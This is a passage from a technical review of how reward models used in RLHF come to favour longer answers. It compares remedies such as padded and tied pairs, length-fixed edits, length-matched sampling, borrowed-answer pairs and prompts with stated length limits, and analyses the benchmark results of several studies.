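For length, $\alpha$ is the fraction of ordinary pairs in the training data, $\lambda_0$ is their average squared length difference, and $\sigma^2$ is the same average for the ties. With 500 one-unit ties, the formula gives two thirds, which corresponds to a weight of 0.270, close to the exact value of 0.268.

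The hinge loss instead gives $w = 0.5$ on the same 1,000 pairs until the developer has added 200 strict padded pairs. At exactly 200, any weight between −0.5 and 0.5 is equally good, and with one more pair the best weight is −0.5. The hinge loss therefore limits the overcorrection but makes the change in $w$ abrupt.

None of these numbers should be taken as a recommendation. They leave out quality, which tends to correlate with length in natural pairs, so training has to divide the credit between the two. A neural network also has no single parameter that controls how it rewards length. It could learn to penalise the phrase "It is important to note that" and still reward long answers that don't contain it.

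The toy model also assumes that training uses all the pairs together and runs until the loss is as small as possible. Bharadwaj and colleagues did neither. They took reward models already trained on about 80,000 pairs and fine-tuned them on 1,000 padded pairs for three passes, with no natural pairs in the length experiment. With strict labels alone, there is no best value of $w$, so its final value depends on the learning rate and the number of steps, not on the ratio of padded to natural pairs. In the linear model, ties alone would take $w$ to zero, because there would be no natural pairs to move it away from zero.

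Zero may not be the right target for $w$. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* leaves open whether human preferences are independent of length. For pure padding, the right weight may be below zero, because most readers would probably choose the shorter version. If they did so two thirds of the time, and the labels on padded pairs reflected that, training on those pairs alone would give $w = -\ln 2$, or about −0.69. A tie label would then leave the weight too high, but it would still be safer than a strict label if the rewriter sometimes adds useful facts.

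### Choosing the ties

Moya and colleagues tested ties with superficial features other than length. In one experiment, they trained a small neural network on data in which such features correlated with quality, then tested it on data with the correlation reversed. Accuracy stayed at about 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 ordinary pairs, but reached about 70% when ties made up a quarter of the training data. More ordinary pairs don't help in the toy model either, because 6,000 wins against 4,000 give the same weight as 600 against 400.

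They also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, to recommend hotels. Price, distance and star rating determined which hotel was better, while details such as the age of the building merely correlated with quality. After ordinary training, the model chose correctly 64% of the time when the correlation was reversed. Adding ties between hotels that were nearly equal in quality but very different in the irrelevant details raised this to 87%, and accuracy on data like the training set stayed at 92%. According to the companion post, ties with less contrast in those details raised it only to 77%. By analogy, a padded copy with three extra words should correct length bias much less than a copy twice as long as the original.

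The current reward model can also learn more from some ties than from others. If it already gives both versions the same reward, the derivative above is zero and the pair does not change the model. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, therefore rank candidate ties by the gap between the two rewards and train on those with the largest gaps. In their test closest to padding, they inserted more emojis into safe answers than into unsafe ones, and made each tie from a safe answer with and without its emojis. On test data that reversed this pattern, training on 500 selected ties gave an accuracy of 68.4%, against 59.3% for 500 random ones. On a version of the hotel task, 300 selected ties did better than 750 random ones.

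A developer could easily rank padded pairs the same way, since this only requires scoring each answer. But the method assumes that the two versions have the same content, and a large gap between their scores may mean they don't. If the gap comes from added facts, as it might with the leaky egg answer, ranking by it would select the worst edits. Srivastava and colleagues give a similar warning about ties made by paraphrasing, since the rewriter can accidentally change the content. A developer should therefore check that both versions make the same claims before selecting pairs this way.

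### Pairs that teach content

Removing a reward model's preference for length doesn't teach it to prefer better content. In the linear model, a padded pair with identical content doesn't change $a$, the weight on content. A reward model trained only on ties could fit them all by giving every answer the same score. Some pairs must therefore teach the model to score better content higher, and natural pairs do this poorly when the better answer is also longer.

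Length-fixed edits fill that gap by changing an answer's content but not its length. The label favours the better version, and since $\Delta \ell$ is close to zero, the pair can raise $a$ without raising $w$. For example, if the egg answer were edited to say that the eggs keep for a month in the refrigerator, it would be wrong but about the same length, and the reward model would have to detect the error to lower its loss.

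Crome uses a looser version of the same idea. A language model lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy, and rewrites an answer to be better or worse on one of them. Srivastava and colleagues don't hold length fixed, so an improved answer may also be longer, and such pairs can increase length bias. They add tied pairs to counter side effects like this. Every version of Crome with tied pairs did better on average than the version with only improved and worsened answers, both on a standard test of reward models and on one where answers are altered without changing their meaning. This suggests that content pairs alone are not enough, though the comparison covers many superficial features at once rather than length alone.

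Kim and colleagues combine length-fixed edits with their relabelled pairs. Let A be a long, wordy answer about storing eggs and B a shorter and better one. A′ is A compressed to about B's length, and A″ is as long as A but has worse content. They want the reward model to learn the order

$$A'' < A' = A < B.$$

Kim and colleagues combined 198,778 relabelled pairs with 213,699 length-fixed ones, which left 412,286 pairs after they removed duplicates. These pairs cover only part of the order. They train the reward model to score B above A′ and A above A″, but not to score A and A′ equally, because the training data excludes ties.

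This still allows a reward model to favor length. Suppose it gives A a score of 1.5, B and A″ a score of 1.0, and A′ a score of 0.5. B leads A′ and A leads A″ by 0.5 each, so the hinge loss is zero on both pairs. But the model prefers the wordy A to B, and it scores A one point above A′ only because A is longer. Adding A and A′ as a tied pair would close this loophole.

Kim and colleagues argue that repeated training on pairs of equal length gradually makes a reward model less sensitive to length. The linear model doesn't predict that, since such pairs don't change $w$. They did find less length bias after fine-tuning, so something else must have contributed. Their length bins are wide, and the remaining length differences within pairs may have reduced $w$. Long fine-tuning on new data may also have overwritten part of what the reward model had learned.

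The length-fixed labels also have a weakness, because the filter checked whether an edit changed the meaning, not whether it made the answer worse. One type of edit, elaboration, adds examples or emphasis. In the Billy Joel sample, an elaboration named hit songs from two of the albums, which many readers would consider an improvement. The training label still marks the original as better, and enough pairs like that would teach a reward model to penalise relevant detail.

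To relabel the pairs, Kim and colleagues discarded the human labels and had a reference reward model score the answers again. They treated a pair as length-biased if more than half of its content-fixed edits reversed that model's choice, and then used the reversed choices as the new labels. No person judged whether B was better than A′. The new labels depend on the further assumption that when two answers are about equally long, the reference model's preference must concern content. It could just as well concern tone, formatting or the fact that GPT-4o-mini rewrote one of the answers. The paper calls the reference model OpenLLaMA-3B, the same name it uses for a base language model without any preference training, so it's hard to say how far to trust the reference model's choices. Having people judge a few hundred of the relabelled pairs would show how often B was the better answer.

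## How reward models respond to padding before and after training

To test whether padded pairs work, researchers edit the length of an answer and see how the reward changes, or they pick out natural pairs in which the longer answer is worse. Ordinary test accuracy can't show whether the padding worked, because held-out pairs usually have the same length skew as the training data.

### Measuring sensitivity to padding

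Bharadwaj and colleagues use two measures. Skew is the share of edited pairs in which the reward model scores the longer version higher. Miscalibration is the share in which the reward model's choice differs from the majority vote of human annotators. For $N$ pairs, they are

$$\text{skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i, \qquad \text{miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |m_i - h_i|,$$

where $m_i$ is 1 if the reward model prefers the longer version of pair $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $h_i$ records the human majority in the same way. A skew of 50% means that the reward model leans neither way. The target is the human skew, which may be lower or higher than that.

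A reward model can have low miscalibration and still disagree with people on many pairs. Suppose people prefer the longer version in three pairs out of ten, and a reward model scores the longer version higher in three different pairs. The model matches the human rate exactly but disagrees with people on six pairs. A model that always picks the shorter version would disagree on only three. Low miscalibration therefore doesn't prove that a reward model can tell useful length from padding.

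Kim and colleagues define a flip ratio as the share of a pair's content-fixed edits that reverse the reward model's preference between the two answers. They classify a pair as length-biased if its ratio is above 0.5. The ratio also depends on the initial difference in reward between the answers. A large difference can hide a length bias, while a small one lets almost any rewording reverse the preference.

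Their other measure uses unedited answers from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two chatbots' answers. It keeps only pairs in which the preferred answer was shorter by at least two of the five length bins, and calculates the share in which the reward model also scores the shorter answer higher. Kim and colleagues call this length-controlled accuracy, but "short-answer accuracy" describes it better. Guessing gives 50%, and always choosing the shorter answer gives 100%.

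### Before training

Bharadwaj and colleagues took 100 one-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4o answered each one and produced a longer and a shorter version using RATE's double rewrite. The team tested four open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on Skywork, a collection of about 80,000 preference pairs. On average, the reward models preferred the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, while the human majority preferred it in 33.7%.

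A high skew is not always a fault, because people can share the preference. The same reward models preferred answers with more structure, such as lists, in 89.5% of pairs, and people preferred them about as often. For length, however, the gap between the reward models and people was 26 percentage points.

The human votes on individual pairs are noisy. Annotators reached a majority on 89 of the 100 length pairs, with an agreement rate of 71.9%. That rate counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds, which implies that all three annotators agreed on only about 14 of the 89 pairs. Random votes between the two versions would be unanimous on about 22. Some dissenting votes may have been ties, which annotators could also choose. The overall lean towards shorter versions is much more reliable than the vote on any one pair, so skew is the better of the two measures here.

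Using a chatbot as the judge would not avoid the problem. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also differed from the human votes, and length was one of the two features on which they differed most.

Kim and colleagues report a flip ratio above 0.5 for 23,651 of 49,861 pairs, or 47.43%. Most ratios were close to 0 or 1, so the edits to a pair tended to flip the reward model's choice either almost every time or almost never. Pairs in the length-biased group averaged about 8.4 flips out of nine or ten edits.

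That percentage does not estimate how common length bias is in ordinary data, because Kim and colleagues restricted the sample to pairs whose longer answer had won. Their formula also counts every reversal, including those in which the reward model first preferred the shorter answer, which do not indicate a preference for length. Above all, the experiment lacks a control edit that rewords an answer without changing its length. A scorer with arbitrary preferences, such as a reference model without preference training, could easily reverse its choice in about half the pairs.

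### After 1,000 padded pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues fine-tuned the four reward models on their 1,000 padded pairs using LoRA, which freezes a network's existing weights and trains small matrices added to them. Length skew fell from 60.1% to 44.9%, which closed more than half the gap to the human figure. They repeated the procedure separately for four other features: vagueness, jargon, structure and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user).

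| Feature targeted | Change in skew, points (95% interval) | Change in miscalibration, points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

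Averaged over the five features, miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the gap between model and human skew fell from 20.5 points to 10.0. Most of the 6.9-point drop in miscalibration came from vagueness and jargon, and only about 0.7 points came from length.

The interval for length miscalibration easily includes zero. It is probably too wide, since it treats the results before and after training as independent samples although they come from the same pairs. But even if the fall of 3.4 points is real, it is weak evidence of better judgment. If training had made the reward models switch from the longer version to the shorter one in a random 15.2% of pairs, and people preferred the shorter version in two thirds of those pairs, as they did overall, miscalibration would have fallen by about five points. The padded pairs clearly reduced the reward models' preference for length, but there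 is no sign that the models learned which longer answers deserved a higher score.

Miscalibration rose for structure and sycophancy, though both intervals include zero. These increases came from training against those two features, not from the padded pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute them to overcorrection. Before training, the reward models preferred structured answers about as often as people did and sycophantic ones less often, so training them to prefer such answers even less moved them away from human preferences.

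Average scores stayed essentially unchanged on RewardBench, a standard test of general accuracy in which a reward model must score the better answer in each pair higher. The team also trained on a mixture of 500 pairs each for length, jargon and vagueness. This reduced length skew to 45.2%, almost the same result as with twice as many padded pairs, but lowered RewardBench scores by about 0.9%.

These results are encouraging for such a small training set. However, GPT-4o made the edits for both training and testing, so the test can't show whether the reward models also became less sensitive to, say, repetition added by another model.

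### After 412,286 edited pairs

Kim and colleagues trained on far more data. They sampled 50,000 pairs from about 699,000, classed 23,651 of them as length-biased, and used edits only for those. This yielded 412,286 training pairs, about 17 for each original pair, so the training set is less varied than one might expect from its size.

They started with an existing reward model built on OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open language model, and fine-tuned all its weights for up to three passes. Short-answer accuracy rose from 24.9% to 49.3%. They also trained a second reward model on the same data, starting from the plain language model, and it reached 50.8%. In plots of reward against length, the original reward model's scores rose strongly with length, while the two new models' scores depended on it much less.

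The LoRA version failed, with a short-answer accuracy of 24.8% and almost the same scores as the original reward model in every category of the other tests. Kim and colleagues blame partial fine-tuning and mention that the final layer, which turns the network's internal state into a reward, stayed frozen. LoRA can't be the whole explanation, because Bharadwaj and colleagues used it with the same rank and scaling and still reduced length skew by 15 points. They used a learning rate twice as high, stronger reward models and different pairs, any of which might explain the different result.

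Short-answer accuracy rose from 25% to 50%, which is also what random scores would give. The original reward model was wrong on three quarters of these pairs because it scored the longer answer higher. If training had destroyed its ability to rank answers, accuracy would have risen by the same amount. The other benchmarks help to show whether the model improved or lost that ability.

| Test | Chance | Original reward model | Fully fine-tuned | LoRA |
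|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-answer accuracy | 50.0 | 24.9 | 49.3 | 24.8 |
| RewardBench: chat | 50.0 | 71.8 | 49.1 | 73.2 |
| RewardBench: hard chat | 50.0 | 48.5 | 51.0 | 49.6 |
| RewardBench: safety | 50.0 | 33.4 | 52.9 | 33.2 |
| RewardBench: reasoning | 50.0 | 42.0 | 49.5 | 42.7 |
| RewardBench 2: factuality | 25.0 | 36.4 | 46.1 | 36.1 |
| RewardBench 2: precise instructions | 25.0 | 27.5 | 19.7 | 24.4 |
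| RewardBench 2: mathematics | 25.0 | 35.0 | 24.4 | 33.6 |
| RewardBench 2: safety | 25.0 | 24.0 | 28.1 | 26.7 |
| RewardBench 2: focus | 25.0 | 23.8 | 19.9 | 23.2 |

On the first RewardBench, fine-tuning raised the reward model's average score from 48.6% to 50.6%. Kim and colleagues stress that the fine-tuned model performs more evenly across categories, but this is because its score in every category moved to within three points of chance. Before fine-tuning, the model did well on chat and badly on safety, as one might expect from a preference for length if good chat answers tend to be long and correct refusals short.

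In RewardBench 2, a reward model has to pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing gives 25%. Kim and colleagues report that the average score rose from 25.0% to 27.6%. But they say the average is unweighted, and the original reward model's five category scores average 29.3%, so the average fell by 1.7 points. The other reward models' averages do match their category scores, and Kim and colleagues' conference paper also gives 25.0%.

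Factuality is the exception, with accuracy rising by almost ten points to 46.1%. That is far above chance for a test with 475 questions, so the fine-tuned model is not simply guessing. The length-fixed edits may explain the gain, since some of them replaced correct facts with wrong ones. But accuracy in mathematics fell by about as much, to chance level. Policies trained with the new reward models improved in later comparisons, which is further evidence that the rewards had not become random.

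The experiment removed most of the reward model's strong preference for length and added some ability to judge facts, but little general judgment. It can't show that the method preserves a good reward model's accuracy, because the original model's accuracy was already low.

Short-answer accuracy would be easier to interpret alongside accuracy on pairs where people preferred the longer answer. Suppose a reward model gets 25% of the short-answer pairs right and 85% of the long-answer pairs. Its average of 55% is slightly better than chance, and the gap between the two scores shows a strong length bias. If training moved both scores to 50%, the bias would be gone, but the model would do no better than chance. If training moved both to 65%, the model would have learned to use content instead of length.

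### Other training methods

*Patterning in Practice* (2026) retrained a reward model after giving less weight to pairs whose chosen answer was longer and more weight to pairs whose rejected answer was longer. Accuracy rose on the hard part of RM-Bench, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. But accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 9.4 points, compared with 1.5 points for the paper's own reweighting method, which doesn't rely on length alone. The length-only version was an untuned comparison, so a careful developer could probably do better. Even so, it illustrates how a reward model can lose useful information along with the bias when length and quality are correlated in the data.

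Srivastava and colleagues report that Crome, which trains reward models on edited pairs, improves accuracy on RewardBench by up to 5.4%, with gains of up to 13.2% on safety and 7.2% on reasoning. Its tied pairs place two answers under an unrelated question, so neither is useful and any remaining difference should be superficial. Crome never edits length directly, so these gains don't show how its reward models respond to padding.

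Two other methods from 2026 use content-fixed edits without training on them as padded pairs. *DynaCF* (2026) shortens redundant text in a chosen answer when that answer is substantially longer than the rejected one. It then weights the original pair in training according to how the reward model responds to the edit. Each edit must first pass several checks. At least 55% of its tokens must normally overlap with the original, or 75% for code, and edits to mathematics and code must keep every number. A pair with no valid edit keeps its original weight. These rules take little compute and would catch many lost facts, but token overlap can't detect the removal of a single "not".

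*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) uses edits only for testing. It takes 300 pairs from RewardBench 2 and compares rewrites of the chosen answer that differ in length but are meant to have the same content. Reward models trained with the paper's additional regularisation term did not favour longer or shorter rewrites in this test, and were more sensitive to whether an answer stayed on topic. Testing both is useful because a reward model that scores at random would pass the length test but fail the topic test.

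### Do recent reward models still favour length?

Kim and colleagues and Bharadwaj and colleagues studied reward models that are no longer the strongest. *One Bias After Another* tests four newer ones, three of them from the second Skywork series, and an older one based on DeBERTa. For each problem, taken from the GSM8K collection of school mathematics problems, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model wrote a correct solution and an incorrect one of similar length, then expanded the correct one to nearly three times its length. The paper measures how often each reward model scores the correct solution above the incorrect one, first using the concise correct solution and then the expanded one.

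| Reward model | Concise correct solution preferred | Verbose correct solution preferred | Difference | Verbose solution preferred after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 | 69.8% |

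DeBERTa did not distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones until the correct ones became longer. The four newer reward models did worse with the verbose solutions, and AllenAI-Llama-8B was only slightly better than chance. The newer models' developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for verbosity, and *One Bias After Another* suggests that this curation overcorrected.

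The reward models might instead have penalised flaws in the added text. The expanded solutions contain new explanation, and a small Llama model may well have introduced mistakes or clumsy passages with it. RATE's double rewrite could help to separate the effect of these flaws from that of length. If a verbose solution regained its score after the same model shortened it again, length would be the more likely cause.

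The last column of the table shows the effect of a correction that needs no retraining. It uses the same kind of pair as padded training, a concise and a verbose version of one answer, but only to find the direction in the network's internal state that separates them. If $\mathbf{h}$ is that state for a given answer and $\mathbf{p}$ is a unit vector in this direction, the corrected state is

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{p}^{\top}\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}.$$

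The final layer then computes the reward from $\mathbf{h}'$. In the newer models, accuracy on verbose solutions recovered by 2 to 19 points, while accuracy on concise ones hardly changed. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. The direction may also capture other marks of the rewriting, so the correction's success doesn't establish what the reward models were penalising.

Length bias looks milder in natural answers. Across all the answers in RewardBench 2, the rank correlation between reward and length was 0.61 for DeBERTa and 0.27 to 0.47 for the newer models. Those figures mix answers to different prompts, some of which call for more text. *One Bias After Another* also generated 64 answers to each prompt and calculated the correlation within each set. For the newer models, it ranged from −0.06 to 0.13 on general instructions and from −0.02 to 0.03 on GSM8K. In 2023,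 Singhal and colleagues found averages between 0.55 and 0.72 with a similar calculation, though they used different prompts and policies.

The newer reward models show little preference for length among ordinary answers to the same mathematics problem, but they give lower scores to solutions that a rewriter has almost tripled in length. The penalty may only become noticeable at such extremes, or it may come from the rewriting. The penalty also makes little practical difference when these models select from ordinary answers. When choosing the best of 64 solutions, the corrected reward models were right 62.8% of the time on average, up from 62.1% before correction. Nearly all of that gain came from DeBERTa, and no newer model changed by more than 0.2 percentage points.

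Hedging a correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure" lowered accuracy more, by 22.6 points on average across the five reward models and four question sets. A simple preference for length would have favoured the extra words. Even when both answers to a GSM8K question were wrong, and hedging was therefore appropriate, the newer models preferred the hedged answer in less than 6% of cases.

Padding therefore has no single effect on reward. Before adding padded pairs, a developer should separately measure how the reward model responds to filler, repetition and caveats. If the model already penalises one kind of padding too heavily, tie labels are safer.

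## Balancing length with existing answers

Padded pairs depend on a rewriter, and the rewriter's mistakes end up in the training data. A developer can avoid that risk by training only on existing answers and changing how often each one appears or which answer it is paired with.

### Length-matched sampling

Length-matched sampling selects or reweights existing pairs so that the longer answer wins no more often than the shorter one. The developer counts the tokens in both answers of every pair and sorts the pairs into bins by the difference in length. In each bin, the developer randomly drops pairs with the more common outcome until the longer and shorter answers win equally often.

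Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs and the longer answer won 600 of them.

| Gap in tokens | Longer answer won | Shorter answer won | Pairs kept | Pairs dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–50 | 180 | 220 | 360 | 40 |
| 51–150 | 230 | 120 | 240 | 110 |
| Over 150 | 190 | 60 | 120 | 130 |
| All | 600 | 400 | 720 | 280 |

The dataset loses 28% of its pairs, including more than half of those with the largest gap. Balancing without bins would remove fewer pairs, since dropping 200 random pairs from the 600 also leaves 400 wins on each side. But the longer answer would still win about 68% of the pairs with a gap of more than 150 tokens, so a reward model could lower its loss by scoring much longer answers higher.

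Narrower bins remove more of these patterns but require dropping more pairs, because longer and shorter answers are rarely preferred equally often in a bin with only a handful of pairs. The overall skew sets the minimum share of pairs that must be dropped. Given the skews Singhal and colleagues measured, a developer would have to drop at least 11.4% of the pairs in WebGPT, 19.2% in Stack and 26.2% in RLCD.

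Reweighting keeps every pair. In the top bin of the example, each of the 60 wins for the shorter answer would get a weight of 2.08 and each of the 190 wins for the longer answer a weight of 0.66, so that each side adds up to 125. The effective sample size, $(\sum w_i)^2 / \sum w_i^2$, where $w_i$ is the weight of pair $i$, is a common measure of how much information weighted data carries. For the whole example it is about 881 pairs, compared with 720 after dropping. The drawback is that a wrong label among those 60 pairs has about twice the effect on training that it would have without reweighting.

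### The 2023 tests

Singhal and colleagues balanced all three of their datasets in this way, with bins 10 tokens wide, and trained a new reward model on each. They also tried two other changes to the training data, confidence-based truncation and random pairing. Each cell below gives accuracy on held-out pairs, followed by the average correlation between reward and length among eight answers to the same prompt.

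| Training data | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.5%, 0.72 | 70%, 0.55 | 80%, 0.67 |
| Length-balanced | 52.6%, −0.13 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 73.1%, 0.62 |
| Low-confidence pairs only | 58.8%, 0.67 | 59.5%, 0.31 | 77.2%, 0.57 |
| Random pairing added | 62.5%, 0.35 | 72.6%, 0.37 | 80%, 0.43 |

On WebGPT, balancing removed the preference for length but also cut accuracy to barely above 50%. Part of that drop is harmless, because a preference for length still raises accuracy on the held-out pairs. But a model that judged content well would score well above 50%. Either the original model had learned little besides length, or the balanced data was too noisy for a model to learn much about content. Stack is better evidence of what balancing does, because the reward model there kept an accuracy of 61.9% with almost no correlation between reward and length.

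RLCD is the exception, since the correlation hardly changed. Singhal and colleagues take this as a sign that length bias can be harder to remove than the imbalance in the data suggests. Some of the correlation may not be bias, though. The better replies in RLCD came from a model instructed to be helpful, and a reward model that has learned to recognise helpful content would score fuller replies higher. Fuller replies are usually longer, so the correlation can't distinguish length bias from a preference for helpful content.

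Singhal and colleagues used confidence-based truncation to test whether easy pairs cause the length bias. They trained a second reward model on roughly the half of the data where the first one had low confidence. Accuracy fell on every dataset, and on Stack it fell to 59.5%, about the same as always choosing the longer answer. On WebGPT, the correlation between length and reward only fell from 0.72 to 0.67.

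Random pairing did best. It adds 25% more pairs, each of which sets the rejected answer to one prompt against the chosen answer to a different prompt. The rejected answer wins because it is at least on topic. The correlation fell on all three datasets, though not to zero, and accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly. Singhal and colleagues point out that the technique doesn't target length as such, but their choice of winner and loser probably helped. Chosen answers in these datasets tend to be longer than rejected ones, and in the added pairs the chosen answer always loses.

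### Answers borrowed from other prompts

*RRM* develops random pairing into a full training method. It attributes a preference to how well an answer serves its prompt and to artifacts that are visible without the prompt, such as length, bold type, bullet points and stock openings. Ordinary preference pairs can't always separate these two causes, because both answers are on topic and a reward model can often choose between them without reading the prompt.

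The method shuffles the dataset twice, so that every prompt gets two random partner examples. That gives six answers: the prompt's own chosen and rejected answers and four borrowed ones. Any two of them can form a pair under the prompt, and three rules set the label:

- If both answers belong to the prompt, the original label stays.
- If only one belongs to the prompt, that one wins.
- If neither belongs to the prompt, the pair is a tie.

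Six answers make 15 pairs. One is the original, eight pair one of the prompt's own answers with a borrowed one, and six are ties between borrowed answers. The 14 new pairs need no annotator or rewriter. Their labels assume that even a rejected answer is acceptable for its own prompt, which *RRM* justifies by noting that a language model usually wrote it for that prompt. The labels can also be wrong when a borrowed answer suits the new prompt. A borrowed refusal, for instance, may be the right reply to a dangerous request, but it would be labeled worse than the prompt's own answers.

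In these pairs, the prompt's own chosen and rejected answers both beat the same four borrowed answers, so across the dataset the winners and losers come from the same pool. Any artifact, even one nobody has thought of, is therefore about as common among winners as among losers. The ties also directly push the reward model towards ignoring artifacts. In the toy model, six ties for every original pair would reduce the weight on length from 0.405 to about 0.06.

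*RRM* applied this to about 700,000 preference pairs from eight public sources. Most of the new pairs were too easy to teach the model much, since an answer about the wrong subject is usually simple to spot. The team therefore first trained an ordinary reward model, ran it on a random half of the new pairs, and kept only those where its predicted probability was at least 0.2 away from the label. A pair with one on-topic answer was kept if the model gave that answer a probability of 80% or less, and a tie was kept if the model gave either answer at least 70%. Together with the original data, this left 2.4 million training examples, which means roughly a third of the tested pairs were kept.

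The filter probably also changed the length balance. In the original data, around 60% of chosen answers were longer than the rejected ones. In the final data, the split was much more even, and the average chosen answer was slightly shorter than the average rejected one. This would be expected if the ordinary reward model had a length bias, because its mistakes would include many pairs in which the off-topic answer was longer.

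Both reward models started from Gemma-2-9b-it, a nine-billion-parameter Google model. Each takes the two answers together as input and outputs the preferred one, instead of scoring them separately.

| RewardBench category | Ordinary reward model | *RRM* | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.77% | 96.51% | −1.26 |
| Hard chat | 51.54% | 65.57% | +14.03 |
| Safety | 78.54% | 83.90% | +5.36 |
| Reasoning | 94.58% | 90.62% | −3.96 |
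| Average | 80.61% | 84.15% | +3.54 |

The gain is concentrated in hard chat, where the ordinary model scored little better than chance. *RRM* suggests that reasoning benefited less because artifacts matter less in mathematics and code, but that would not explain why the reasoning score fell by four points. More likely, borrowed answers train the model to judge relevance, which does not help it tell a right solution to a mathematics problem from a wrong one, since both are relevant. Around 70% of the final training examples contain at least one off-topic answer, so a smaller share than before compare two solutions to the same problem.

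Accuracy on RewardBench doesn't show which artifacts the method removed. In a separate experiment, the team planted an artifact by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of a random 10% of the chosen answers, then trained both *RRM* and an ordinary reward model on the altered data. They sampled 8 or 64 answers to each test prompt, added the phrase to between 5% and 50% of them, and used each reward model to select the best. *RRM* selected answers with the phrase less often than the ordinary model did, even though the method used no prior information about the phrase. Because all of the answers were written for the prompt in question, this is evidence against the worry that a neural network could learn to ignore length when an answer is off topic but still use it to choose between two good answers.

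However, the ties seem to contribute little. When the team left them out, the policies trained with the reward model were almost as good and gave answers of the same length. The pairs that set a prompt's own answer against a borrowed one may be enough by themselves, because filtering leaves only those that were difficult for the ordinary model.

### Stated length limits

*RRM* assumes that ordinary reward models can ignore the prompt. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*. They trained six reward models on OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations, and then replaced each test prompt with either the words "empty prompt" or a prompt from another conversation. Accuracy hardly changed. For example, a reward model based on Llama-3.1-8B scored 56.3% with the right prompts, 60.1% with empty ones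 and 61.4% with wrong ones. The six models made the same choice as before in more than 85% of cases. Always picking the longer answer would have scored 59.8%.

Their remedy compares one answer under two prompts. Take the 44-word answer about storing hard-boiled eggs and suppose it is the chosen answer in its pair. Adding "in 30 words or less" to the question produces a prompt that the answer fails to satisfy, so the answer should score higher under the plain question. For the rejected answer, Cai and colleagues add a limit that it does satisfy, and the answer should then score higher with the limit than without it. If $x_{\text{fail}}$ and $x_{\text{meet}}$ are the two extended prompts, the loss is

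$$-\log \sigma\big(R(x,y^+) - R(x_{\text{fail}},y^+)\big) \;-\; \lambda \log \sigma\big(R(x_{\text{meet}},y^-) - R(x,y^-)\big),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the relative weight of the two comparisons. Training also includes the ordinary preference pairs.

Both comparisons are necessary. With either one alone, the reward model did not learn to follow length limits, and its accuracy on content fell back to about the level of ordinary training. With only the first, it learned to lower the score whenever the prompt contained a length limit, even when the answer respected it.

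Cai and colleagues also tried a simpler approach, adding a length limit to the prompt and training on two different answers, one of which broke the limit. The reward models quickly learned to check the limit, but they became worse at judging content than the ordinary models.

For the main test, GPT-4o rewrote each held-out pair into two versions, one where the chosen answer is longer and one where it is shorter, so always picking the longer answer scores 50%. The comparison includes ODIN, which learns separate rewards for quality and length.

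| Base model | Ordinary training | ODIN | Response-conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 59.1% | 56.1% | 69.6% |
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | 60.8% | 63.6% | 71.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.3% | 60.9% | 70.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 59.3% | 67.6% | 73.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.0% | 60.4% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 55.6% | 60.9% | 72.4% |

The gains are large and consistent. The test relies on GPT-4o to preserve the content, but the training answers were unedited, so the reward models can't have learned to recognise GPT-4o's style. In another test with three versions of the same answer at different lengths, the ordinary models' scores rose with length, while the response-conditioned models' scores varied much less.

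The reason the method works is less clear. Each new comparison has the same answer on both sides, so the difference in length is zero and, in the linear model, the pair leaves the weight on length unchanged. Cai and colleagues propose that a reward model that learns to treat length as an explicit requirement is less likely to use it as a hidden one. A simpler explanation is that only the prompt differs between the two sides, so the network has to use the prompt to tell them apart. If so, the method is closer to *RRM* than to length-matched sampling.

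### Balanced samples for choosing training data

A biased reward model can also do harm before policy training starts, if a developer uses it to choose which preference pairs to keep. In *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) train small reward models on separate criteria, such as honesty and helpfulness, and keep the pairs on which these models agree most strongly. Without a length correction, the selection heavily favoured pairs whose chosen answer was much longer than the rejected one.

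They therefore balance the data for the small reward models. Let $f^+$ be the share of pairs in which the chosen answer is at least as long as the rejected one, and $f^-$ the share of the rest. The sample then draws the first group with the adjusted share

$$\hat{f}^+ = \frac{e^{f^+/\tau}}{e^{f^+/\tau} + e^{f^-/\tau}},$$

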